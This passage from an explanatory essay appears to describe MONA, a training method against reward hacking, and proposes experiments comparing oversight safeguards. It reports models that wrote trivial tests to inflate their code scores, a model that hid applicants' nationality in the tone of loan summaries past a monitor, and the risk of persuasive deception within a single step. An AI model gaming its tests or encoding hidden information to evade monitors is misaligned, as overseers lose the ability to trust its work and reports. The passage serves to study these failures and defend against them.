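With ordinary reinforcement learning, the credit for step *i* is

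*r*ᵢ + *γr*ᵢ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …

where *r* is the reward at each step and *γ* is the discount factor. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) replaces this with

*r*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ

where *a*ᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer must make it without seeing what the step led to. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns only the steps that the overseer expects to be useful.

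In the main experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge scored the tests for correctness but not thoroughness. The invented scores below, which assume no discounting, show why leaving out thoroughness matters.

| Strategy | Score for the tests | Score for the code | Ordinary credit for writing the tests | MONA credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
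| Thorough tests | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Easy tests | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Ordinary training favours the easy tests, while MONA gives the model no reason to prefer them. In the experiment, ordinary training produced high scores, but the model had learned to write trivial tests, and its code did badly on thorough tests it hadn't seen. The MONA model scored lower during training but better on the hidden tests.

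In a second experiment, a model summarised loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then made decisions from the summaries. The data were invented so that nationality always predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. Given two applicants with identical finances, one English and one Welsh, it wrote a more doubtful summary for the English applicant. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality did not detect this. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.

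Farquhar and colleagues then calculated the approval by having a frozen copy of the model finish the task and using the result, instead of asking an overseer. The model again hid nationality in the tone. This is evidence against giving early steps credit based on how an episode turned out, as Faraday's judge does when it weights each turn. But the experiment had only two steps, and its outcome score rewarded the use of nationality. A hindsight judge that examined the whole episode might detect the weak baseline.

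MONA would suit slow research in one respect, because the agent could learn from a step without waiting for the project's result. Overseers could also take their time, since the method allows approval to come from prediction markets or even whole research projects. Agents can also learn from imperfect approval. In a simple simulation where an agent could block a camera to collect its reward twice, agents still learned the intended behaviour from noisy approval if they looked the right number of steps ahead.

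Under MONA, an agent can't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. Research may depend on such moves more than most work does, and the experts in Si, Hashimoto and Yang's study were poor at predicting which ideas would succeed. MONA also doesn't prevent deception within a single step, so an agent could still win approval for a bad experiment by describing it persuasively. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems and recommend better monitoring first.

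### Comparing the safeguards

Developers could compare these methods on machine-learning tasks that take under an hour, where they can measure the true outcome of every episode but keep it out of training. They would train four copies of one agent, each with a different reward.

| Copy | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| A | A fixed scoring program |
| B | A hindsight judge with a hidden rubric that can rerun code |
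| C | The same judge, corrected by random audits |
| D | MONA, with an overseer who approves each step before seeing its results |

Every 20 updates, a separate team would repeat a sample of each copy's experiments with new data and random choices, and record how good the work was and how often its main claim failed. If Falck and colleagues are right, B's claims should fail less often than A's as training continues. D's true results would show how much good research an overseer excludes by failing to foresee its value. Developers should run C twice, with audit results arriving after 20 updates in one run and after 500 in the other, to measure how much the delay reduces the value of those results.

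The study proposed earlier, in which teams carry out plans from Goel and colleagues' trained and original models, could also test for over-optimization. Reviewers would score each project before and after the work, as they did for Si, Hashimoto and Yang, who found, with only 43 projects, that one group's scores fell 1.8 points more than the other's. If the trained model's plans scored higher before the work but no higher after it, rubric scores for plans would be unsafe to use as a reward without real results to correct them.
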